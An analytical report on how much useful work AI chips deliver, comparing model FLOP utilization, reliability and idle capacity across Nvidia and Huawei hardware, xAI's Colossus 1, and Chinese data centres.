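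MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × rated speed per chip)

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few.

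Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, an average of 12.6 million tokens a second. Each of its 6,144 chips has a rated speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

(6 × 23.4 billion × 12.6 million) ÷ (6,144 × 2,250 trillion) ≈ 13 percent

Reflection reports higher figures of 21 percent when the run was going smoothly and 18 percent averaged over all steps, including slow periods after restarts. The 13 percent also covers time when the run made no lasting progress, because something had failed or because Reflection was using the cluster for other work. Productive time was 77 percent of the total, and 77 percent of 18 is about 14, close to the result from the token count.

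The number format chosen for the rated speed can change MFU just as much. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software, gives a speed of 368 trillion operations per second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 37 percent of the H100's 16-bit rated speed but only 19 percent of its 8-bit rated speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides by the 16-bit rated speed even though the chips use 4-bit numbers. The result is useful for comparing throughput, but it doesn't measure how close the chips come to their 4-bit limit.

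Developers also differ in which operations they count. Reflection leaves out the core of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That core accounted for only about 2 percent of the arithmetic in the main training stage, but its share grows with the length of the text. In later stages, Beam's MFU fell to 13.7 percent on contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent on 512,000. Some of that decline is probably due to arithmetic that the chips did but Reflection didn't count.

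### Results on Nvidia and Huawei chips

The idea that a good training run reaches about 40 percent of rated speed comes from older reports. Google reported 46 percent for PaLM in 2022, and Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, both dense models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, but several recent runs fall well short of that, even on Nvidia chips. *Mecellem Models* (2026), for example, reports about 20 percent for adapting small dense models to Turkish legal texts on H100s.

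| Source | Chips | Model | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 Nvidia GB300s | Mixture of experts, 501 billion parameters | 21% steady, 18% average |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | 1,024 Nvidia H100s | Mixture of experts, DeepSeek-V3 | 37% of 16-bit speed, 19% of 8-bit |
| *Mecellem Models* | Nvidia H100s, 400 in one phase | Dense, 1.7 and 4 billion | 19% to 21% |
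| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | About 6,000 Huawei Ascends | Mixture of experts, 718 billion | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues | 384 Ascend 910Cs | Mixture of experts, 505 billion | 19% |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 Ascend 910Cs | Dense, about 7 billion | 48% |

The Nvidia and Huawei MFU values overlap, and the type of model makes more difference than the maker of the chip. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower MFU because chips must constantly send tokens to experts on other chips, which took 19.5 percent of each step in the 505-billion-parameter run. But these models need much less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, so a developer may get a better model from the same chips despite the lower MFU.

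MFU is a share of each chip's own rating, so a slower chip does less work at the same percentage. At 21 percent MFU, a GB300 training Beam did about 470 trillion useful operations per second. A 910C training the 505-billion-parameter model did about 135 trillion. The GB300 was therefore about 3.5 times as fast, although its rating is only 3.0 times as high. On this evidence, the 910C does about a seventh less useful work, relative to the GB300, than the ratings suggest. The true shortfall may be larger, because the 910C run used 384 chips, which are much easier to coordinate than the 6,144 used for Beam.

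DeepSeek's better-known figure for the 910C, 60 percent of the H100's performance, is harder to interpret. Blablová and Rahman take it to mean 60 percent of the H100's rated speed, or 593 trillion operations per second. That would be about 80 percent of the 910C's rating, whereas the H100 reached only 70 to 75 percent of its rating in tests of pure matrix multiplication. The 910C would then be the more efficient chip, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints about its software. If DeepSeek instead compared actual speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, or 56 to 60 percent of its rating. This reading is more plausible and implies a discount of about a fifth relative to the H100.

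Both discounts are smaller than the gains engineers have made by tuning software for chips they already had. Huawei raised the MFU of Pangu Ultra MoE from 18.9 to 30.0 percent while expanding the cluster from about 4,000 chips to 6,000. Together these changes multiplied training speed by 2.4, and the higher MFU contributed more than the extra chips. Sun and colleagues raised the MFU of their small dense model from 36 to 48 percent by replacing the training software.

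China Telecom also sped up training without adding chips, partly by designing its model around the chip's weaknesses. Its engineers describe the 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic but short of memory bandwidth, so they chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10 percent faster. In tests on 1,024 Ascend processors, three further software changes cut the time for a training step from 36.4 seconds to 24.5.

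These results probably overstate what an average Chinese company gets from Ascend chips. Most of the Huawei figures come from Huawei's own engineers, who know the hardware best and have a reason to publish their successes. Nvidia's benchmark is flattering too, because it forces tokens to be spread evenly among the model's experts, which real training doesn't guarantee.

### xAI and Colossus 1

The most widely reported case of low MFU is at xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, which SpaceX bought in 2026. xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia chips that spring. The Information reported that its MFU had recently been around 11 percent, citing a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40 percent.

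Some outlets took the figure to mean that xAI was getting the work of only 60,000 chips. Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part* arrives at this number by taking 11 percent of 550,000, a slightly higher estimate of xAI's stock. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* makes the same mistake in writing that 89 percent of the computing power was going to waste. No operator reaches 100 percent, so the fair comparison is with a well-run cluster. Against a norm of 40 percent, xAI had the equivalent of about 140,000 well-run chips:

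500,000 × 11 ÷ 40 ≈ 140,000

The 40 percent standard may be too demanding. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* credits Meta and Google with 43 to 46 percent utilization across their fleets, but those numbers are suspiciously close to the published results for Llama 3 and PaLM, which were single runs of dense models. xAI's chips would equal about 260,000 well-run ones if the standard were the 21 percent that Reflection reached with Beam.

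It is also unclear what xAI measured. The Information attributes the low figure partly to the uneven pace of research, with chips sitting idle while staff study experimental results. Those pauses lower MFU only if xAI counts chips that have no job. If it does, the 11 percent reflects both idle time and slow running, and the better comparison is Beam's 13 percent, which covers a whole run including stoppages.

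Explanations of the 11 percent figure focus on Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis. Tom's Hardware applies the figure to this site alone, although The Information gives it for all of xAI's chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, says the site has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run that uses all three types, the faster GB200s finish each step early and sit idle until the others finish.

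The mix of chips can explain only a small part of the problem. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site's total is about 250,000 H100e. If every GB200 slowed to the pace of an H100, the total would fall by 12 percent, to 220,000. Engineers could reduce that loss by giving the faster chips more work.

Slow links are a more likely cause of serious trouble. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a June 2026 Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to train models across Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away. An ageing network and delays between the sites hampered the training. According to *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (卜), SpaceX decided to rent out Colossus 1 instead of fixing it, and kept its newer, more uniform sites for its own models. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and SpaceX didn't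 respond to its questions.

The tenant was Anthropic, which was rationing access to its Claude models because it had too little compute. On 6 May 2026 it announced that it would take over the whole site (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). Anthropic expected to gain more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts within a month, and said the capacity would serve Claude subscribers. A mixed cluster is much better suited to serving models than to training them, because each group of chips can run its own copy of a model, so an H100 in one group doesn't slow a GB200 in another.

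Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent compute. Mirae Asset had estimated that the site could earn $5 billion to $6 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to the two companies. Musk had also warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips.

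The lease didn't change America's chip count, but it almost certainly increased the work those chips did, because they went from a company that struggled to use them to one that was short of capacity. A single company's difficulties have little effect on the national total, however, since half a million chips are a few percent of an American stock of about 14 million H100e.

### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

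Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In a podcast interview quoted by ChinaTalk, he calls AI "a parallel computing problem" and asks why China can't combine four or ten times as many chips, given its cheap energy. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and they achieve little else if China already has enough compute. He has personally lobbied President Trump against them.

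Huawei builds its largest systems on the same principle. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 12 racks, as *StrataCL* (2026) describes. Multiplying the specifications of single chips gives a rough comparison with Nvidia's standard rack of 72 GB200s, if one uses the B200's figures for memory:

| | CloudMatrix384 | 72 GB200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit rated speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 289 | 180 | 1.6 |
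| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |

Huawei's system has five times as many chips and is ahead on every line, so using more chips can make up for using weaker ones at this scale. But Blablová and Rahman calculate that a 910C does only about half as many operations per unit of energy as a B200, and they note that Huawei's links carry less than half as much data as Nvidia's.

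ChinaTalk replies to Huang by comparing two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, with the newest ones tightly linked in a few data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, mostly older chips, H20s and general-purpose hardware. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of models, because Huaweiopolis's chips lack modern number formats, memory bandwidth and fast links.

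For inference, this conclusion doesn't follow from the example. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. If a quarter of the 6.5 million weaker chips in Huaweiopolis were H20s, those H20s would have more combined bandwidth than all of Nvidiana's chips, assuming that Nvidiana's newest are Blackwells. Requests from different users are independent, so an operator can spread them over many small groups of chips. Huaweiopolis would pay more for electricity and equipment, and some of its oldest chips might be useless for large models, but it could probably serve more users than ChinaTalk allows.

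ChinaTalk's argument is stronger for the largest training runs, where every added chip means more communication. But it overstates the problem when it suggests that slow links can stop a model from learning because updates arrive out of sync. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips wait for one another, so slow links lengthen training without changing the result. China Telecom has used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to pretrain a model with 285 billion parameters, and Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascends. These runs show that training on thousands of weaker chips is practical, but they are weak evidence about runs on 100,000 chips, where the links between groups of chips matter much more.

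Training now also includes inference, which supports Huang's argument. After the main training stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and learns from the successful attempts. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for this stage of Beam and assigned four to five times as many to generating attempts as to updating the model. A country with many chips that are poor at training could use them to generate the attempts and save its best chips for the rest of the work.

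Supply is a simpler problem for Huang's argument. By Epoch's figures, Huawei would have to make seven times as many chips as Nvidia to match its output, but it makes a quarter as many.

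## Failures, repairs and worn-out chips

Large training jobs also stop when something breaks, often several times a day. Chips waiting for a restart do no useful work, however high their MFU is while the job is running. The productive time share accounts for these losses, and it depends on how often the hardware fails, how many chips the job uses and how quickly the operator can restart the job.

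### Why one chip can stop thousands

The chips in a training job must exchange results at every step, so one dead chip stalls all the others. The operator must find the faulty server, swap in a spare, reconnect all the chips and reload the last saved copy of the model. The job then repeats the work it had done since that copy was saved. A chip that slows down, perhaps from overheating, can be harder to deal with because it slows the whole job to its own speed without triggering an error message.

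Chip failures disrupt inference less than training. Operators usually run many copies of a model, so a dead chip stops only the copy that uses it. The model's parameters don't change during inference, so a failure loses only the answers being written at that moment. But one copy of a large model can occupy hundreds of chips, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), mostly Huawei engineers, note in *ReviveMoE* that a single failure can halt such a copy. Restarting DeepSeek-V3 on 80 Ascend chips took them 83 seconds. They cut this to 10 by moving users' requests to the healthy chips and continuing without the failed one. Even at one failure a day, the slower restart would take up only a tenth of a percent of the copy's time.

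Short jobs are fairly safe from chip failures. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists no chip failures among the brief jobs that tested finished models on one cluster. Chip reliability therefore matters most for long training runs on many chips.

### Checkpoint arithmetic

Suppose that a chip fails on average once every m hours and that chips fail independently of one another. A job with N chips then has N/m failures an hour, so the average time between failures is:

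M = m ÷ N

If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or about six years, a job running on 10,000 chips fails about every five hours. Many of these failures are fixed by a reboot and the same chip goes back to work, so the 50,000 hours are not a chip's lifespan.

To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the job's state that includes the model's parameters and its place in the training data. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a save takes time s, the job saves at intervals of T, and a restart takes time R, then:

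share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The middle term assumes that failures strike on average halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM), a result known as the Young-Daly approximation, and the formula becomes:

share of time lost ≈ √(2s/M) + R/M

For 10,000 chips with a two-minute save and a 15-minute restart, M is 300 minutes:

√(4/300) + 15/300 ≈ 12% + 5% ≈ 17%

If the chips fail three times as often, M is 100 minutes:

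√(4/100) + 15/100 = 20% + 15% = 35%

The less reliable chips therefore deliver about a fifth less work in this example, not two-thirds less. With only 1,000 chips, the losses would be about 4 and 8 percent. The approximation somewhat overstates large losses. A fuller formula in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives 16 and 32 percent for the two 10,000-chip cases.

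Good software can remove most of this loss. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 1 percent. It copies the state to other machines' memory while the chips compute. It also keeps a few tested machines on standby, so a job can resume within a minute or two of many common faults. With a checkpoint at every step and a two-minute restart, the losses in the example fall from 17 and 35 percent to about 1 and 2 percent, plus the small slowdown from saving. Unreliable chips are therefore a much bigger problem for an inexperienced operator than for ByteDance.

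### What operators have measured

Meta's 2024 training run for its largest Llama 3 model is still the most widely cited case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run was still productive more than 90 percent of the time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The formula would predict a 23 percent loss with a two-minute save and a 15-minute restart, so Meta must have been faster than that.

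Kokolis and colleagues studied two Meta research clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s over 11 months and 4 million jobs. In jobs with up to about 4,000 chips, the time between failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of chips, as it would if chips failed independently. But one cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other 2.3, although both followed the same design. Heavier workloads may explain the difference. In the less reliable cluster, the rate also varied over time from about 2.5 to 17.5, partly because of a driver bug and a few bad network links. Analysts therefore can't rely on a single failure rate for a chip model.

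ByteDance used ByteRobust on 9,600 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation to train a dense model for three months and a mixture-of-experts model for one month. The system resolved 175 incidents in the first run and 125 in the second, of which 20 and 31, respectively, were stops that engineers made to change the code or data. Up to 97 percent of the time was productive. When ByteRobust can't identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspects, because idling a few healthy machines wastes less computing time than keeping thousands waiting for a diagnosis. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, reported 98.48 percent availability on tens of thousands of accelerators in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

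*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most detailed recent report on very large clusters. It gives a productive share of 95 to 97 percent for a job with about 32,000 chips. Faulty memory was the most common cause of interruptions. Silent errors, in which a chip keeps running but calculates wrongly, were the hardest to diagnose. Engineers traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

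Meta expects a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes about 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into groups of about 8,000 chips, each with its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group drops out for repair while the others keep training. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent. They tested it once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s. Training stalled for about three minutes when they shut down one group, and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The 80 percent estimate assumes a total stall of only three minutes, which seems to rely on software fixes that Meta hadn't yet retested at that scale.

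The 18-minute interval is also shorter than expected from Meta's own data for the smaller job, which had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers a day. With eight chips to a server, the same rate would produce a failure every 50 minutes in a 100,000-chip cluster. Even with ordinary 10-minute restarts, 80 percent of the time would then be productive. Larger clusters may fail more often per chip because they need more network equipment, or the two figures may count different things. Other estimates fall in between. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites a calculation that if each network link lasted five years on average, a 100,000-chip cluster would still have its first failure within half an hour.

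The table converts the published figures to chip-hours per failure, assuming eight chips per server where necessary. It includes a small cluster that had 17 failures in 55 days, reported in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Definitions of failure differ, and the ByteDance figures leave out planned code changes.

| Source | Chips | Chip-hours per failure | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, first cluster | 16,000 A100s | 30,000 | Not comparable |
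| Kokolis and colleagues, second cluster | 8,000 A100s | 82,000 | Not comparable |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 51,000 | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues, dense model | 9,600 Nvidia chips | About 130,000 | Up to 97% |
| Wan and colleagues, mixture of experts | 9,600 Nvidia chips | About 70,000 | Up to 97% |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 Nvidia chips | 39,000 | Not comparable |
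| Salpekar and colleagues, existing job | About 32,000 | 83,000 | 95% to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, largest cluster | 100,000 | 30,000 | 44%, or an estimated 80% with the new method |

New hardware tends to do worse at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 recently introduced accelerators, where the longest run without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours in five months. The average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about 10 minutes as the operators automated detection and repair. Reflection's productive share for Beam, on Nvidia's new GB300s, was 77 percent. That is also well below the best results, though the figure counts time when Reflection used the cluster for other work.

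The best American and Chinese operators seem to lose similar amounts of time on Nvidia chips, so this lost time has little effect on a comparison between the two countries. It could still matter for runs on 100,000 chips, for inexperienced operators and for chips that fail more often than Nvidia's.

### How reliable are Huawei's chips?

Huawei's Ascends may be such chips, but there appears to be no public failure rate for any of them. Huawei's paper on ReviveMoE calls failures unavoidable in deployments that span hundreds of Ascends, but uses failure rates from other companies' clusters to illustrate the problem. Huawei has also said it cut daily training failures by 70 percent, but it gave no starting figure (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). After a 70 percent cut, the chips could be very reliable or still much less reliable than Nvidia's.

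The largest reported training run on Chinese chips is Meituan's LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained on more than 50,000 accelerators. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Meituan says the run finished without a rollback (a return to an earlier checkpoint). This claim may mean only that the training never went wrong mathematically, in which case the run could still have had many crashes and ordinary restarts. Meituan hasn't published the failure rate or the time lost.

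Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days and describes this as consistent with Meituan's own report. If the chips were 910Bs, with a rated speed of 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the run used about 18 percent of their rated capacity from start to finish. Beam's equivalent figure was 13 percent. This is mildly encouraging for Chinese hardware, but it doesn't separate the effect of reliability from that of MFU. An overall figure of 18 percent could result from an MFU of 30 percent with 60 percent productive time, or an MFU of 20 percent with 90 percent productive time.

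DeepSeek's experience is harder to interpret. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. They didn't identify their source or the cause. Crashes, slow links or the work of rewriting software could each have been responsible. They also argued for strict export controls, and the reported delay supports that argument. Thirteen months later, SemiAnalysis was much more positive. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software and hardware ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

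On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) quotes the company as saying the system already handles large-scale user traffic. Half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user got about 138 tokens a second. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also describes the code as the version DeepSeek uses in production. This is good evidence that Ascends work for inference, but little evidence of how they perform in long training runs, because a service with many copies of a model can keep serving users despite failures that would stop a training job. As of August 2026, Cunningham thought DeepSeek still reserved Nvidia chips for its most important training.

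The most negative accounts are older and anonymous. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman relayed developers' complaints that Huawei's software often crashed, and wrote that the domestic chip supply had a high defect rate. They also put the yield, or share of manufactured chips that work, below 50 percent at SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC. A low yield reduces the number of chips Huawei can sell, but it doesn't show that the chips it sells will fail sooner.

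If Ascends failed three times as often as Nvidia's chips, a 10,000-chip training job would lose about a fifth of its output with the ordinary restarts in the example, and much less with software like ByteDance's. A loss of a fifth is about as large as the discount for the 910C's weaker software. It would barely change a 25-fold gap in production, but it could determine whether a Chinese company trusts Ascends with its most expensive training run.

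### Chips that never come back

Some failed chips can't be repaired, but estimates that add up past sales still include them. For example, Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The sum of 1.3 million includes every chip that has since failed permanently, and ChinaTalk's total for China has the same problem.

No operator seems to have published survival rates for a whole fleet of AI chips. The Llama 3 training run gives a rough upper estimate of losses. Interruptions that Meta blamed on a faulty chip or its memory affected the equivalent of 8 or 9 percent of the chips a year, depending on whether one uses the report's counts or its percentages. Permanent losses were probably lower, because some of those chips would have worked again after a reset or repair. Kokolis and colleagues found that Meta replaced chips about three times as often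 in the less reliable of its two clusters. Repair doesn't always solve the problem. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, so the model's developers exclude them from large runs.

Newer chips don't necessarily last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often per H100 as per A100.

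Attrition has a small effect on a fast-growing stock because most of the chips are young. If cumulative purchases double every nine months, the average chip is about 13 months old, and a loss of 9 percent a year would have removed about 9 percent of all chips bought. A loss of 3 percent a year would have removed about 3 percent. But if a country bought the same number of chips every year for five years, the 9 percent rate would have removed about a fifth of them. Chip counts therefore become less accurate when supply slows, as it might under tighter export controls. The main chip counts don't adjust for ageing, although statisticians routinely do so when they measure a country's machinery.

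Chips waiting for repair also reduce the share in service. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on training with failed chips, assumes that replacing broken hardware takes three to five days. At the hardware failure rate of the Llama 3 run and four days per replacement, only about 0.15 percent of chips would be out of service at any time. But about 9 percent of closely linked 64-chip groups would be missing at least one chip, and software that needs every chip in a group could not use them. Operators can reduce this loss by keeping spares or adapting their software, which matters more for large linked systems such as Huawei's CloudMatrix384.

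Smuggled chips may stay out of service longer because their owners can't rely on the manufacturer for repairs. Kokolis and colleagues note that permanently damaged hardware needs repair or replacement by a vendor. The owner of a smuggled Nvidia server may instead have to find a part on the grey market or take one from another machine. If repairs took 40 days instead of four, about 1.5 percent of chips would be out of service at any time, and roughly one eight-chip server in nine would have at least one chip out of service.

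The operators' skills matter too. In an early 2025 article, ChinaTalk quotes an unnamed expert in the Chinese press who said that speculators had put hoarded Nvidia cards into "a random data center" without solving problems of stability and fault tolerance. The expert was describing hoarders in general, not only buyers of smuggled chips. A large Chinese technology company could probably maintain smuggled chips much better. No one has published measurements of how long smuggled chips last, but even if a fifth of the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's estimate had failed, the total available to China would fall by only about 3 percent.

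## How much installed capacity sits idle

A working chip can sit idle because nobody has installed it, rented it or assigned it work. Estimates of how much of China's AI capacity is idle range from almost none to 80 percent. They differ so widely partly because people use "utilization" for several different measurements and partly because some of the best-known figures describe buildings rather than chips.

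### Five measures with one name

*中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, distinguishes five measures: how many racks hold equipment, whether the machines are switched on, how heavily the chips are loaded, how much useful training they do, and how much capacity earns money.

A hypothetical data centre shows how much measures of capacity can differ. The building has room for 10,000 chips, but the owner has installed 5,000 and keeps 4,500 of them switched on. Customers have contracts for 4,000. On average, 2,700 chips are running a job at any moment, and those jobs get 30 percent of the chips' rated speed after time lost to waiting, restarts and saving progress.

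| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | 5,000 installed ÷ 10,000 places | 50% |
| Machines switched on | 4,500 switched on ÷ 5,000 installed | 90% |
| Chip load | 2,700 running a job ÷ 4,500 switched on | 60% |
| Effective training throughput | Useful operations ÷ rated speed of the busy chips | 30% |
| Capacity sold | 4,000 under contract ÷ 5,000 installed | 80% |

The centre does as much work as 810 chips would at their full rated speed. That is 16 percent of what the installed chips could do at that speed, and 8 percent of what the building could do if it were full of chips. The owner and a critic could both be truthful if the owner told an investor that utilization is 80 or 90 percent and the critic put it at 8 percent.

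Three of the measures correspond to terms in the formula for delivered compute. The switched-on rate is close to the share in service, chip load is close to occupancy, and effective throughput combines productive time with MFU. The share of racks filled isn't in the formula because an empty rack contains no chips to count. Capacity sold isn't in it either, because it can be higher than chip load when customers pay for chips they don't use.

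Reports on real centres often give only one or two of the five. 心智观察所 repeats a *Science and Technology Daily* report on a centre planned for about a thousand chips in western China. The centre had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30 percent of the servers in them. Together, these figures imply that less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. The centre still costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

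The government's target is ambiguous. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* describes it as getting at least 60 percent of the country's data centres online, while The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes it as a utilization rate of at least 60 percent for every centre. If officials measured utilization by filled racks, an operator could meet the target by installing servers that nobody uses.

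### Where the 80 percent came from

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review wrote that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. Other publications then broadened the claim. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* applied it to new data-centre capacity and dropped "up to" from its subheading. Wccftech's *Has the AI Data Center Bubble Popped in China* said that more than 80 percent of all China's AI computing resources were idle. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) says that as many as 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle, citing only the MIT Technology Review article.

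心智观察所 objects to the bank's figure because a claim about new AI capacity had become a claim about all data centres, most of which also host websites, company databases and ordinary cloud services. The figure was also more than a year old by then, and demand had grown enormously. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026) cites official figures that put China's daily use of AI models at about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

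JPMorganChase also explains the idle capacity differently. The 2025 reports blamed weak demand, whereas the bank writes that China has plenty of buildings and power but too few advanced AI servers to put in them. A chip count overstates what China can do if the centres are full of chips that nobody wants, but it is accurate if they stand empty because they have no chips.

An older figure, of less than 5 percent use, has a similar problem because it covers only CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, and only privately held machines. *Tech war*, Pan's 2024 report on a glut of AI data centres, cites the figure from a government-backed finding.

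### Three better figures

The most specific national figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to 科技四少, CAICT found that China's AI computing supply in 2025 was about 3.8 billion card-hours, of which users consumed 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. A card-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) repeats the numbers. Neither article names the CAICT publication or explains which centres it covers.

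The total is too small to describe the whole country. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives:

3.8 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 434,000 chips available all year

1.4 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 160,000 chips in use all year

China owns far more than 434,000 AI chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI computing centres, cites sales of more than 2.7 million accelerators in China in 2024 alone. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, which by themselves would hold at least 420,000.

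A difference in units can't explain the gap either, unless CAICT's "card" is unusually fast. China's official total in mid-2025 was 788 EFLOPS. If that were spread over 434,000 chips, the average Chinese chip would be 1.8 times as fast as an H100, but Huawei's 910C is rated at only about four-fifths of an H100's speed.

The figure therefore probably covers only a subset of centres, perhaps those that rent to outside customers. According to CAICT's study, operators usually price pretraining by the server-month, and fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a particular task) and inference by the card-hour. A statistic in card-hours might therefore come mainly from rented fine-tuning and inference, and would then miss most of what ByteDance or Alibaba does on its own machines.

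Tencent Cloud's figure of 30 percent has a clearer derivation. Zhang Jin, who runs its solutions business, told a 2026 industry meeting in Shanghai that average GPU utilization in Chinese AI centres was below 30 percent. According to 科技四少, Zhang multiplied two averages, 0.6 for how fast the chips run and 0.5 for how full they are:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

科技四少 concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power goes to idle chips. By Zhang's numbers, however, the idle share is 50 percent, and the rest of the loss comes from chips working slowly. Zhang's figure of 0.6 for the working chips can't be a share of their rated speed unless Chinese centres are far better than the published training runs. CAICT's study describes reaching 40 to 50 percent of rated speed (MFU) as fairly excellent. Zhang may have compared the chips with a well-tuned system instead. Tencent Cloud sells services that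 promise to reduce these losses.

The third figure, also about 30 percent, comes from the AI research institute of the server maker Inspur. All three Chinese articles repeat it, but none explains how Inspur calculated it. 科技四少 treats CAICT, Inspur and Tencent Cloud as independent sources that reached the same conclusion, but their figures agree partly because they use different definitions. The Tencent figure comparable to CAICT's 36.8 percent is 50 percent, which measures how full the chips are, and it is unclear which of the two numbers Inspur's figure should be compared with.

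ChinaTalk's two estimates together imply that fewer than 10 percent of the chips available to China are busy, which is well below all of these averages. If the count of 2.8 million H100e is right, Nick Corvino's estimate of the Chinese workload is probably too low.

### Full servers and empty centres

Averages also hide large differences between operators. In its own study, CAICT writes that load varies widely across AI centres and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing improvement.

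| Operator or centre | Reported rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Paratera, a computing company | 90% to 95% of computing power used | 科技四少 |
| Ningbo AI supercomputing centre | Over 80% of computing power used | CAICT |
| Lichuan AI computing centre | Over 80% filled within three months of opening | CAICT |
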